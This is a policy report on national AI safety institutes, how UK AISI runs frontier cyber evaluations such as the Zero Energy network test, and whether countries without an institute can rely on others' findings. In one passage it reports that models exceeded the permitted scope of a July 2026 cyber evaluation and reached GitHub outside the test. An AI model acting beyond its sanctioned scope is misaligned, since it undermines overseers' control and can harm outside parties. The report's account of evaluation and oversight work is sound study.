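# AI safety institutes outside the United States and United Kingdom, and what countries without one know about frontier risk

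## What an AI safety institute does and what frontier-risk expertise requires

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and other governments have since set up their own. Some have "security" in their names instead of "safety", but they are the same kind of body. They mainly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They look for frontier risk, the chance that such models will cause severe harm, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control.

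As of December 2026, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, India and France each have an AI safety institute. The European Union has an AI Office that does part of the same work, and Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute. A few of these bodies can test a powerful model before its public release, while others mostly write guidance or coordinate university research. Many countries have no such body, and whether they can understand frontier risk from what others publish depends a good deal on what the testing involves.

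### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, could break into a well-protected company network without human help.

Evaluators first have to choose which threat to measure. UK AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, starting with questions in a chat window and moving on to "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model had completed any at that level before April 2025. But each puzzle tests a single skill, and a real intruder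 has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI needed to test whether models could carry out a whole intrusion.

Then the testers build the task. For the April test they used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and that it needed harder tests.

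The harder test was Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6.2 Astra faced in November. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps, a private security firm, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find a way in that nobody had planted, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

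Testers first need access to the model, because OpenAI's models run on computers that OpenAI controls. UK AISI had pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its developer releases it, and tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, just before the launch. It also had access to the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. UK AISI tests models this way to measure the most they can do, because with the safeguards on, a tester may learn only that the safeguards work. It examines the safeguards separately, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

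During the run the model works as an agent, issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next, for hours at a stretch. In April UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at the limit, so a tester who allows too few tokens will underrate the model. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. By Constantin's account, its median time was 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). These results should be discounted somewhat, because Zero Energy still had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

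A minister can make little of a model's success rate without a comparison to human performance. UK AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. It also tracks a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in the working time of human experts, that a model can complete at a given success rate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at an 80% success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon almost threefold in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it almost sixfold.

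Finally, testers tell the developer what they found, including what went wrong. According to OpenAI, UK AISI told the company on 3 August 2026 that models had exceeded the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. UK AISI counted 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. The testers had left live internet access on so that the agents could download tools. UK AISI also had to notify GitHub, a software platform outside the test that the agents had reached.

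UK AISI's private advice to ministers cannot be traced, but one of its tests led to public official advice within about three weeks. The institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December and judged that they supported OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. The UK's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, then published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to organisations in general.

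### The ingredients of expertise

Frontier-risk expertise is a government's own ability to test frontier models, judge other people's tests and turn the findings into decisions. Based on the steps above, it requires specialist staff, access to models, computing power and test software, classified knowledge of threats, and a route to decision-makers.

Staff look like the scarcest of these, at least in cyber testing. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price come to about $2,000, which is trivial compared with five months of work by people who can design a secure network and recognise a new kind of attack on it. A government also has to pay for that work more than once. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", but the models beat it the first time they were tested on it.

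Anyone can use a released model with its filters on, and anyone can download and test an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, without asking permission. Testing an unreleased model, or a closed one with its filters off, requires the developer's consent. Institutes also need repeated access, because test results can become wrong when a developer updates a model under the same name. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The version tested in April had failed to solve Cooling Tower.

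Computing and software are probably the easiest parts to get from abroad. UK AISI made its testing software, Inspect, publicly available in May 2024, and when a developer hosts the model, the tester needs little hardware beyond what the simulated network runs on. Testing a large open-weight model costs more because the tester must run it on rented or owned machines.

Classified knowledge is harder to assess from outside. A realistic test reflects what attackers do and where defences fail, and intelligence and security agencies have unpublished information about both. The NCSC, which reviewed the Zero Energy design, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. How much secret information went into the design is unknown. The need for classified knowledge is presumably greater for biological and chemical weapons, since a government would not want to publish which steps in making a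 weapon stop most people.

An institute differs from a good university laboratory in its route to decision-makers. With the right access, a laboratory could obtain the same result on Zero Energy, but it could not count on the national cybersecurity agency to have reviewed the test beforehand and be ready to act on the result.

A country can get some of this second-hand. UK AISI's April report came with advice on security updates, access controls and logging that organisations in any country could follow. But a test result of "solved in every run" calls for a rather different response if safeguards were off, there were no defenders and a setup error favoured the model. A government needs at least a few people who know why those conditions matter.

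### The British and American institutes

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government created in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to mark a focus on security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its stated mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It also coordinates the international network of government testing bodies, formed in 2024.

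In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the science department that had housed UK AISI and moved the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, where the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, oversees it. On paper, this gives it about as direct a route to decision-makers as a technical body can have. Its weak point is that developers grant access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed by February 2026 to let the institute test models before release, but it experienced a loss of access that September.

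The American body has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and redirected it towards national security and American competitiveness. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In October CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

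NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's mission, which includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. The center works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. It also examines foreign models for backdoors, and one recent subject was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISSI is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so a country that relies on its findings would be taking evidence from an office whose duties include opposing some of that country's own rules.

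The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has broad access to models. In 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, based on figures in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

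The center's leadership changed repeatedly over the same year. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By October the White House planned to take on three of the center's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften the center's findings, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money.

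The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. It still issues guidance on testing methods. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using an AI system. Other countries can therefore still learn CAISSI's methods, but they no longer see the results of its tests.

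### Testing, regulating and funding

Neither UK AISI nor CAISSI can order a company to hand over a model. That power belongs to regulators, the clearest example being the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The AI Office can demand documents, carry out evaluations and require changes, and a company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Legal power solves all or most of the access problem, but a regulator also needs people who could build a Zero Energy or interpret the result.

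Research programmes are different again, because they pay other people to study AI safety. Canada's institute does part of its work through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and India's relies on a hub with "spokes" in universities and companies. This funding trains specialists whom a testing institute would later want to hire, but it doesn't by itself give researchers security clearances, a minister's attention or access to unreleased models.

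In practice, bodies combine these roles. UK AISI gives grants as well as running tests, and the AI Office has a regulator's powers but also belongs to the international network of testing bodies. A body's name is therefore a poor guide to what its government knows. Britain can run a test like Zero Energy even though it has no general AI law, while a country with a strict law and a well-funded research programme may have nobody in government who could run one.

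## The arguments for and against each country having its own institute

A government with nobody who could run a test like Zero Energy can hire such people, or it can rely on what the British find, which is much cheaper. How much a country loses by relying on the British depends on how much the testing governments share and how much a government without experts can do with what it receives.

### The case against

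Most of the cost of an evaluation comes before the first run, as it did with Zero Energy. Once UK AISI has published a result, a hundred governments can read it at no more cost than one. Economists call this a public good, because one user leaves no less of it for the next and the producer cannot keep anyone from using it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the idea to frontier tests. Whoever builds the test pays for the experts and the validation, while regulators, companies and the public benefit without paying. The cost also rises as models improve and outgrow the old tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI safety research in general the same way, with high upfront costs and large benefits to people who did not pay.

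On this view, it would be wasteful for twenty countries to each build their own version of Zero Energy. If that is right, smaller institutes are probably mostly repeating what UK AISI has already found, and a country that only reads the British results can probably protect itself about as well as one that runs its own tests.

Skilled people are scarce too. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the more established institutes at 20 to 30 staff each. It described officials who can credibly claim expertise in AI governance and safety as a small but growing community. A new institute that hires five of them may take them from a team where they would achieve more. One sign of this would be institutes that have money and a mandate but write guidance because they cannot find people to build tests.

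Testing also takes up developers' time, usually in the busy weeks before a launch. CSIS warns that making a company prove a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions would be inefficient and often prohibitively costly. Microsoft, which has an interest in this argument, helped pay for the CSIS report. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, likewise worries about developers having to satisfy many institutes with different expectations. But while testing is voluntary, developers can refuse it, so if the burden is real, we should expect them to admit two or three institutes and turn the others away.

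### The case for

A country that relies on its partners gets only what they choose to share. Thurnherr sorted the information that the British and American institutes hold by whether sharing it with the international network would serve their own interests, and concluded that they should share testing software, evaluation standards and lessons about running an institute by default. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and the results of finished evaluations, because methods that draw dangerous abilities out of a model would also help someone misuse it. By default, they should not share results from before a model's release or access to the model, because they could lose the developer's trust if something leaked.

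A partner country would therefore get the results late, even though it would get the tools early. It would also be affected if its partner lost access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access took 17 days to return. Any government waiting for British results would have had to wait too. How much this matters in general depends on when the testing institute knew something, when its partners knew it, and whether they ever received anything that it did not publish. One place to look for evidence is UK AISI's May 2026 agreement to share research findings with Australia's institute.

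Another argument for national institutes is that threats and languages differ between countries. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls for an institute that would test models developed in Africa and study risks in the region, work that a British or American institute has little reason to do. This argument is weaker for frontier risk in the narrow sense. Companies in Nairobi and London run much the same software, so a model that can break into one network can probably break into the other. The argument is stronger for safeguards, because a model might refuse a dangerous request in English and comply in Swahili. Running the same safeguard test in several languages would show how large the difference is, but a foreign institute could do some of that work. In June 2026, UK AISI published a five-language test of whether AI systems admit to being AI.

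The remaining argument is that a government without its own experts cannot judge what others tell it. This is the strongest objection to free-riding, and it has a theoretical basis.

### Absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it depends largely on what the firm already knows. They called this ability absorptive capacity. One of their illustrations comes from programming classes, where students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. A firm acquires this knowledge largely by doing its own research, which therefore improves its ability to use other people's research as well as producing findings.

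In the standard account of free-riding, the more rivals' findings leak out, the less reason a firm has to pay for research. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that a firm benefits from leaked findings only if it can absorb them, so leaks can also be a reason to do more research. They tested this with spending data from 1975 to 1977 for 1,719 business units of 318 American firms. They could not measure directly how hard outside knowledge was to learn, so they assumed that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science. Research spending rose with the relevance of basic science to an industry but not with the relevance of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more of it leaked, though this result fell just short of significance under one of the statistical methods.

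By their account, learning from outsiders is harder when a field moves fast, when new findings build on old ones, and when much of the knowledge is unwritten. All three conditions apply to testing frontier models, and a reader without a background in it could easily misjudge a result like the one on Zero Energy.

Cohen and Levinthal also described "lockout", in which a firm that fails to invest early in a fast-moving field misses the signs that it should. By the time it notices them, catching up costs more, so investing looks even less attractive. By the same logic, a ministry with nobody who can tell a routine improvement in AI from an alarming one will see no reason to hire someone who can. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that "middle powers", meaning countries with some weight in AI but far less than the United States or China, underestimate the pace of progress.

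The theory should be applied to governments with care, because its evidence comes from American manufacturers in the 1970s, who were competing for profit. That evidence shows that firms spent money as though absorptive capacity mattered, which is weaker than showing that the firms that spent more learned more. The theory also makes an exception for knowledge that outsiders can use without special expertise, since doing your own research adds nothing to your ability to absorb it. Some of what UK AISI publishes is of this kind, such as its advice to install security updates. The theory therefore predicts that governments without experts will cope well with plain advice, but that when a result needs interpretation they will respond late, misread it, or repeat the developer's own account of it.

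### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing team costs a country 20 a year and knowing the risk is worth 40 a year. A country without a team can get a share *s* of that value from its partners.

With a team, the country ends up with 40 − 20 = 20. Without one, it has 40*s*. It gains by building only if the value that its partners cannot supply is greater than the cost of the team:

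40(1 − *s*) > 20

This holds when *s* is below 0.5. If partners share generously and *s* is 0.8, a team would add only 8 but cost 20, so the country does better without one (32 without, 20 with). If *s* is 0.3, the team adds 28 and is worth building (20 with, 12 without).

Now take ten such countries and add up what they gain between them, after paying for any teams.

| Who builds a team | Total gain if *s* = 0.8 | Total gain if *s* = 0.3 |
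|---|---|---|
| All ten countries | 200 | 200 |
| One country | 308 | 128 |
| No country | 0 | 0 |

With generous sharing, the ten countries do best when one builds an institute and the others read its findings. But the builder gets 20 and each reader gets 32, so every country would prefer that another one build it. If they all wait, there are no findings to share, *s* falls to zero and every country gets nothing.

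That outcome need not last, since any one of the ten would then gain 20 by building alone, although they could lose years waiting for each other. It does last if the team costs 50, because no country would pay 50 for something worth 40 to itself, even though the ten together would get 328 of value from it. Rising test costs push real countries towards this second case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same underinvestment in AI safety between countries, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) analyses the whole field in these terms.

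*s* also depends on a country's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to use what its partners publish. Suppose partners publish enough for an *s* of 0.8, but a government without experts can use only 0.3, and a small team of experts to interpret the work, costing 4, closes the gap. A country with no team gets 12, one with a full institute gets 20, and one with the small team gets 32 − 4 = 28, which makes the small team the best choice. But if partners hold back so much that even an expert reader can get only 0.3, the small team leaves the country with 8, less than the 12 it would get with no team, and a full institute is again the best choice.

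### Specialising, pooling and interpreting

Most proposals fall between having every country copy UK AISI and leaving most countries with nothing. They differ over which part of the work a country can safely leave to others.

CSIS favours specialisation within the international network. Members would divide the work according to their expertise, capacity and money, with the British, American and Singaporean institutes doing more of it and countries such as Kenya and Australia contributing in narrower ways. In 2024, CSIS thought it was too early to assign particular tasks. It also suggested that a country's influence should match its contribution, and that newcomers might have to show a minimum of expertise before joining. That condition would prevent a country from relying on the network instead of having any experts of its own. Cohen and Levinthal similarly concluded that taking part in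 a joint research venture is only some of the cost to a firm, because each member must also invest in its own ability to use the results.

Thurnherr warns that too much specialisation could lead to a research "monoculture", and wants several institutes to scrutinise important results and methods. UK AISI's setup error in Zero Energy shows why a second team is useful. Joint testing may also be difficult to organise. The network has run a pilot with UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, but each tool came from a single member. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) judged international cooperation harder on evaluations than on shared protocols or verification methods.

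The British think tank Chatham House, in *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), proposes that the network do more in a crisis, with members using it to share information about threats and support response teams that work across borders. The alternative for a middle power is to align itself with the United States or China, offering data or energy in return for access to models. Chatham House objects that alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

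Pooling goes further than specialisation, because the countries share one institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes a single institute for Africa that would work with a network of researchers across the continent. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible worldwide "Safety Project" with its own engineers, computing power and access to models, on the grounds that safety is a public good and may be underfunded. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes developing the existing network into an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the worked example, if ten countries each pay 2 towards one team and *s* is 0.8, each ends up with at least 30, compared with 20 from building alone.

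A shared institute does not sit inside any one government, so each member still needs someone at home who can read its findings and get them to a minister. The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to a regional institute so far. In 2024, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, doubted that the office could do the job. It noted that the office was originally meant to enforce the AI Act and still had no head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. By comparison, UK AISI published its first progress report after 81 days. If pooling works, member states should be content to use the shared body's findings, but at least one, Germany, decided in 2026 to create its own institute as well.

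The least expensive option is a small team that interprets other people's work. The Centre for Future Generations comes closest to arguing for this. It sees institutes as a way to build "state capacity". In its view, a government facing an uncertain technology should first gather information and prepare to act quickly, and the institute that helps it do so need not be the body that acts. Cohen and Levinthal had doubts about relying on a few such people, whom they called gatekeepers. A gatekeeper's knowledge is only useful if colleagues know enough to understand it, and in a fast-changing field it is often unclear who in the organisation needs which information. A ministry with three AI experts would gain little if no one in the cybersecurity agency could understand them. Hiring consultants is also a problem, because outsiders do not know how the organisation works.

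### Institutes without legal powers

Some critics doubt that even a full institute achieves much without the power to give orders. The Japanese, British and American institutes all lack that power, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

In November 2026, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called UK AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers over model access and of any power to halt a release. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn UK AISI into an independent regulator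 with enforcement powers. Even the responsible minister, Kanishka Narayan, thinks that testing is not enough and that countries must build up their defences, according to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026).

Independence is also a concern, because an institute that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, calls this "particularly tricky", because the close relationship that raises fears of capture also gives the institute access to the models.

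The British government replies that testing makes models safer without compulsion. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that developers work with the institute to strengthen safeguards based on its findings, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Having no powers over companies may even help it gain their cooperation. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with UK AISI because it did the best work, though the Centre called this evidence anecdotal. The Centre also suggested that a body that enforces the law may find it harder to win companies' trust. That is a reason to keep testing and enforcement separate, but it is a weak argument against a legal right of access because, as Thurnherr notes, goodwill matters less once an institute can compel companies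 to share information.

Legal powers would not supply the knowledge either. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found that many existing British regulators lack technical expertise in AI as well as resources and powers. The powers would also have limited reach in most countries, since American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. The sceptics are probably right that a government with an institute can be well informed but unable to act on what it learns. Their argument would be weaker if there were clear, independently confirmed examples of a developer delaying or changing a release because of an institute's findings.

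## Counting the institutes and rating national capacity

As of December 2026, nine countries, including Britain and the United States, have some kind of AI safety institute. The table groups governments by what their body mainly does, and its last column shows which were members of the international network of government testing bodies as of July 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Body and date | Host | In the network? |
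|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating testing institute** | | | |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, then the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Yes (coordinator) |
| United States | CAISSI, November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Yes |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Yes |
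| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Yes |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Yes |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Yes |
| **Coordinating or grant-making institute** | | | |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Yes |
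| France | INESIA, January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Yes |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | No |
| **Another body doing the work** | | | |
| European Union | AI Office, May 2024 | European Commission | Yes |
| China | Several research bodies, among them the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | No single host | No |
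| **Announced only** | | | |
| Germany | Institute decided on 8 June 2026 | Federal government | No |
| **No known institute** | | | |
| Kenya | None | None | Yes |
| Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | None | None | No |

The line between testing institutes and coordinating ones is blurry, and Canada's could be counted as either. *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes a body that evaluates advanced models and develops ways to test them. But the institute also funds outside research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which makes it look more like a grant programme. Australia's is the least certain of the six testing institutes because the government announced it only on 25 November 2025. The American center belongs in the top group even though it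 has no permanent director, a vacancy that Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported in November.

Japan's and South Korea's institutes are both active. They held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). The Korean side presented its model evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

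The latest official evidence for members of the network is AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from July, which credits the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes with new papers on testing. India is outside the network, so its row relies on the announcement of its institute by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, on 30 January 2025. Germany counts as "announced only" because *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) still described "virtual beginnings" and an unsettled scope in August. It is harder to confirm that a country has no institute than that it has one, because governments seldom announce that they are not founding one. The last two rows could therefore be missing a small or little-known body.

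### How the network formed

The international network began as a promise between governments, most of which had no institute at the time. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States) and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. They praised efforts to "create or expand" public institutions that test AI or write guidance on it, and declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network.

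The agreement did not require any signatory to found an institute. The signatories listed steps that they "may" take, such as exchanging evaluations and sharing information about models' risks "as appropriate". The UK government described the agreement in stronger terms that day, announcing that it had committed nations to work together to launch a network of bodies similar to the UK's own institute.

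Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the summit. According to CSIS, Germany and Italy were potential members at that point because they had signed the statement. The ten initial members that November included neither country, but did include Kenya, which had not signed. Countries evidently did not need an institute to join, since Kenya had none and Australia did not announce one until a year later.

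The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The network's mission statement (2024) described them as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which could include countries without an institute. They agreed to work together on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Inclusion meant sharing information and technical tools with countries in every region and at every level of development, but only "where appropriate". Of the four areas, it offered the most to governments without testers.

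Most of the new money, more than $11 million from governments and foundations, was for research on synthetic content such as deepfakes and AI-generated abuse images rather than on frontier risk, according to NIST's November 2024 fact sheet on the launch. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other qualities, and three of the institutes had already run a first joint test. On the day of the launch, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, announced a separate taskforce for the most sensitive subjects, including cyberattack and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Only American agencies belonged to it, so the United States was already planning to do its national-security testing outside the network.

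In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and took their present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably played a part too. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year, and Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, noted that France and others already appeared to be moving away from safety around the Paris summit of February 2025. The new name also drops "institutes", which is fitting because at least one member does not have an institute.

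Members pursue national interests in the network as well as shared ones. The American center hosted the San Diego meeting, and two months later NIST (2026) announced that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The network's membership had not changed when it met again in Seoul in July 2026. AISI listed the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Italy and India had not joined. The members had just finished their first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. Governments outside the network can read it too, so membership makes less difference to knowledge of testing methods than it might seem.

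### Why published counts disagree

Published counts of institutes vary widely because some writers count governments that signed a summit declaration, some count members of the network, and some count bodies that are operating.

| Group | Countries | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Also signed |
| Governments that agreed in Seoul to set "red lines" on AI risk, May 2024 | 27 | Also agreed |
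| Signatories of the Seoul statement on AI safety science, May 2024 | 10 | Also signed |
| Members of the network, November 2024 to July 2026 | 9 | Also a member |
| Countries with an institute in mid-2024 | 4 | Had the AI Office |
| Countries with an institute in December 2026 | 9 | Has the AI Office |
| Countries whose institute mainly tests, December 2026 | 6 | Has the AI Office |

The figures for the large summit groups come from Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. Countries did not need an institute to sign those declarations. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted four countries that had an institute in mid-2024: Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. Canada had announced one by then but did not found it until November, so counting announcements would have given five.

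The table counts nine countries in the network and nine with an institute, but the two groups are not the same. Kenya is in the network without an institute, and India has an institute but is not in the network.

The institutes' founding dates are also unclear. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), dates Singapore's body to June 2022, when it opened as the Digital Trust Centre, but it became the country's AI safety institute only in May 2024. The choice of date determines whether Singapore's institute came before Britain's or after Japan's. For France, CFG lists an AI Evaluation Center dating from July 2024, which involved the computing research institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory LNE. The French government created INESIA six months later.

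Official wording doesn't always show which countries have an institute. The network's mission statement distinguished institutes from "government mandated offices", but in July 2026 AISI described the network as bringing together "Institutes" in all ten places, including Kenya, which has never announced one.

### Who is missing

Italy signed the Seoul statement, but it is the only G7 country that has neither founded an institute nor decided to found one.

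The G20, the group of large economies, has 19 member countries besides its two regional unions. Eight of them have an institute, China does the work through other bodies, and Germany has made its decision on one. The remaining nine are in the table's last row. They include Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, each with well over 100 million people, so the gap isn't limited to small states that couldn't afford a testing team.

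The network has no members from Latin America or the Middle East, and Kenya is its only member from Africa. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes a continental institute with Kenya's membership as its foundation. The institute would set up local teams to work on particular problems, such as misinformation, and help national regulators build their ability to handle risks.

### A rating of 24 countries

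Counting institutes gives no indication of what a country can do. A study that tries to get closer is Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published in November. It rates the readiness of 24 countries to deal with the risks of frontier AI:

- **High income (13):** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.
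- **Upper-middle income (8):** Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Turkey and Vietnam.
- **Lower-middle and low income (3):** Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

The researchers divided readiness into six areas, including laws and institutions, technical evaluation and international cooperation, and split these into 22 indicators. Each indicator has several yes-or-no questions, 130 in all, which the researchers answered from public information such as laws, official websites, membership lists and companies' technical reports. To count, laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026, and records of action, such as a penalty or a published report, had to date from January 2024 or later. The answers determined each country's tier on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D.

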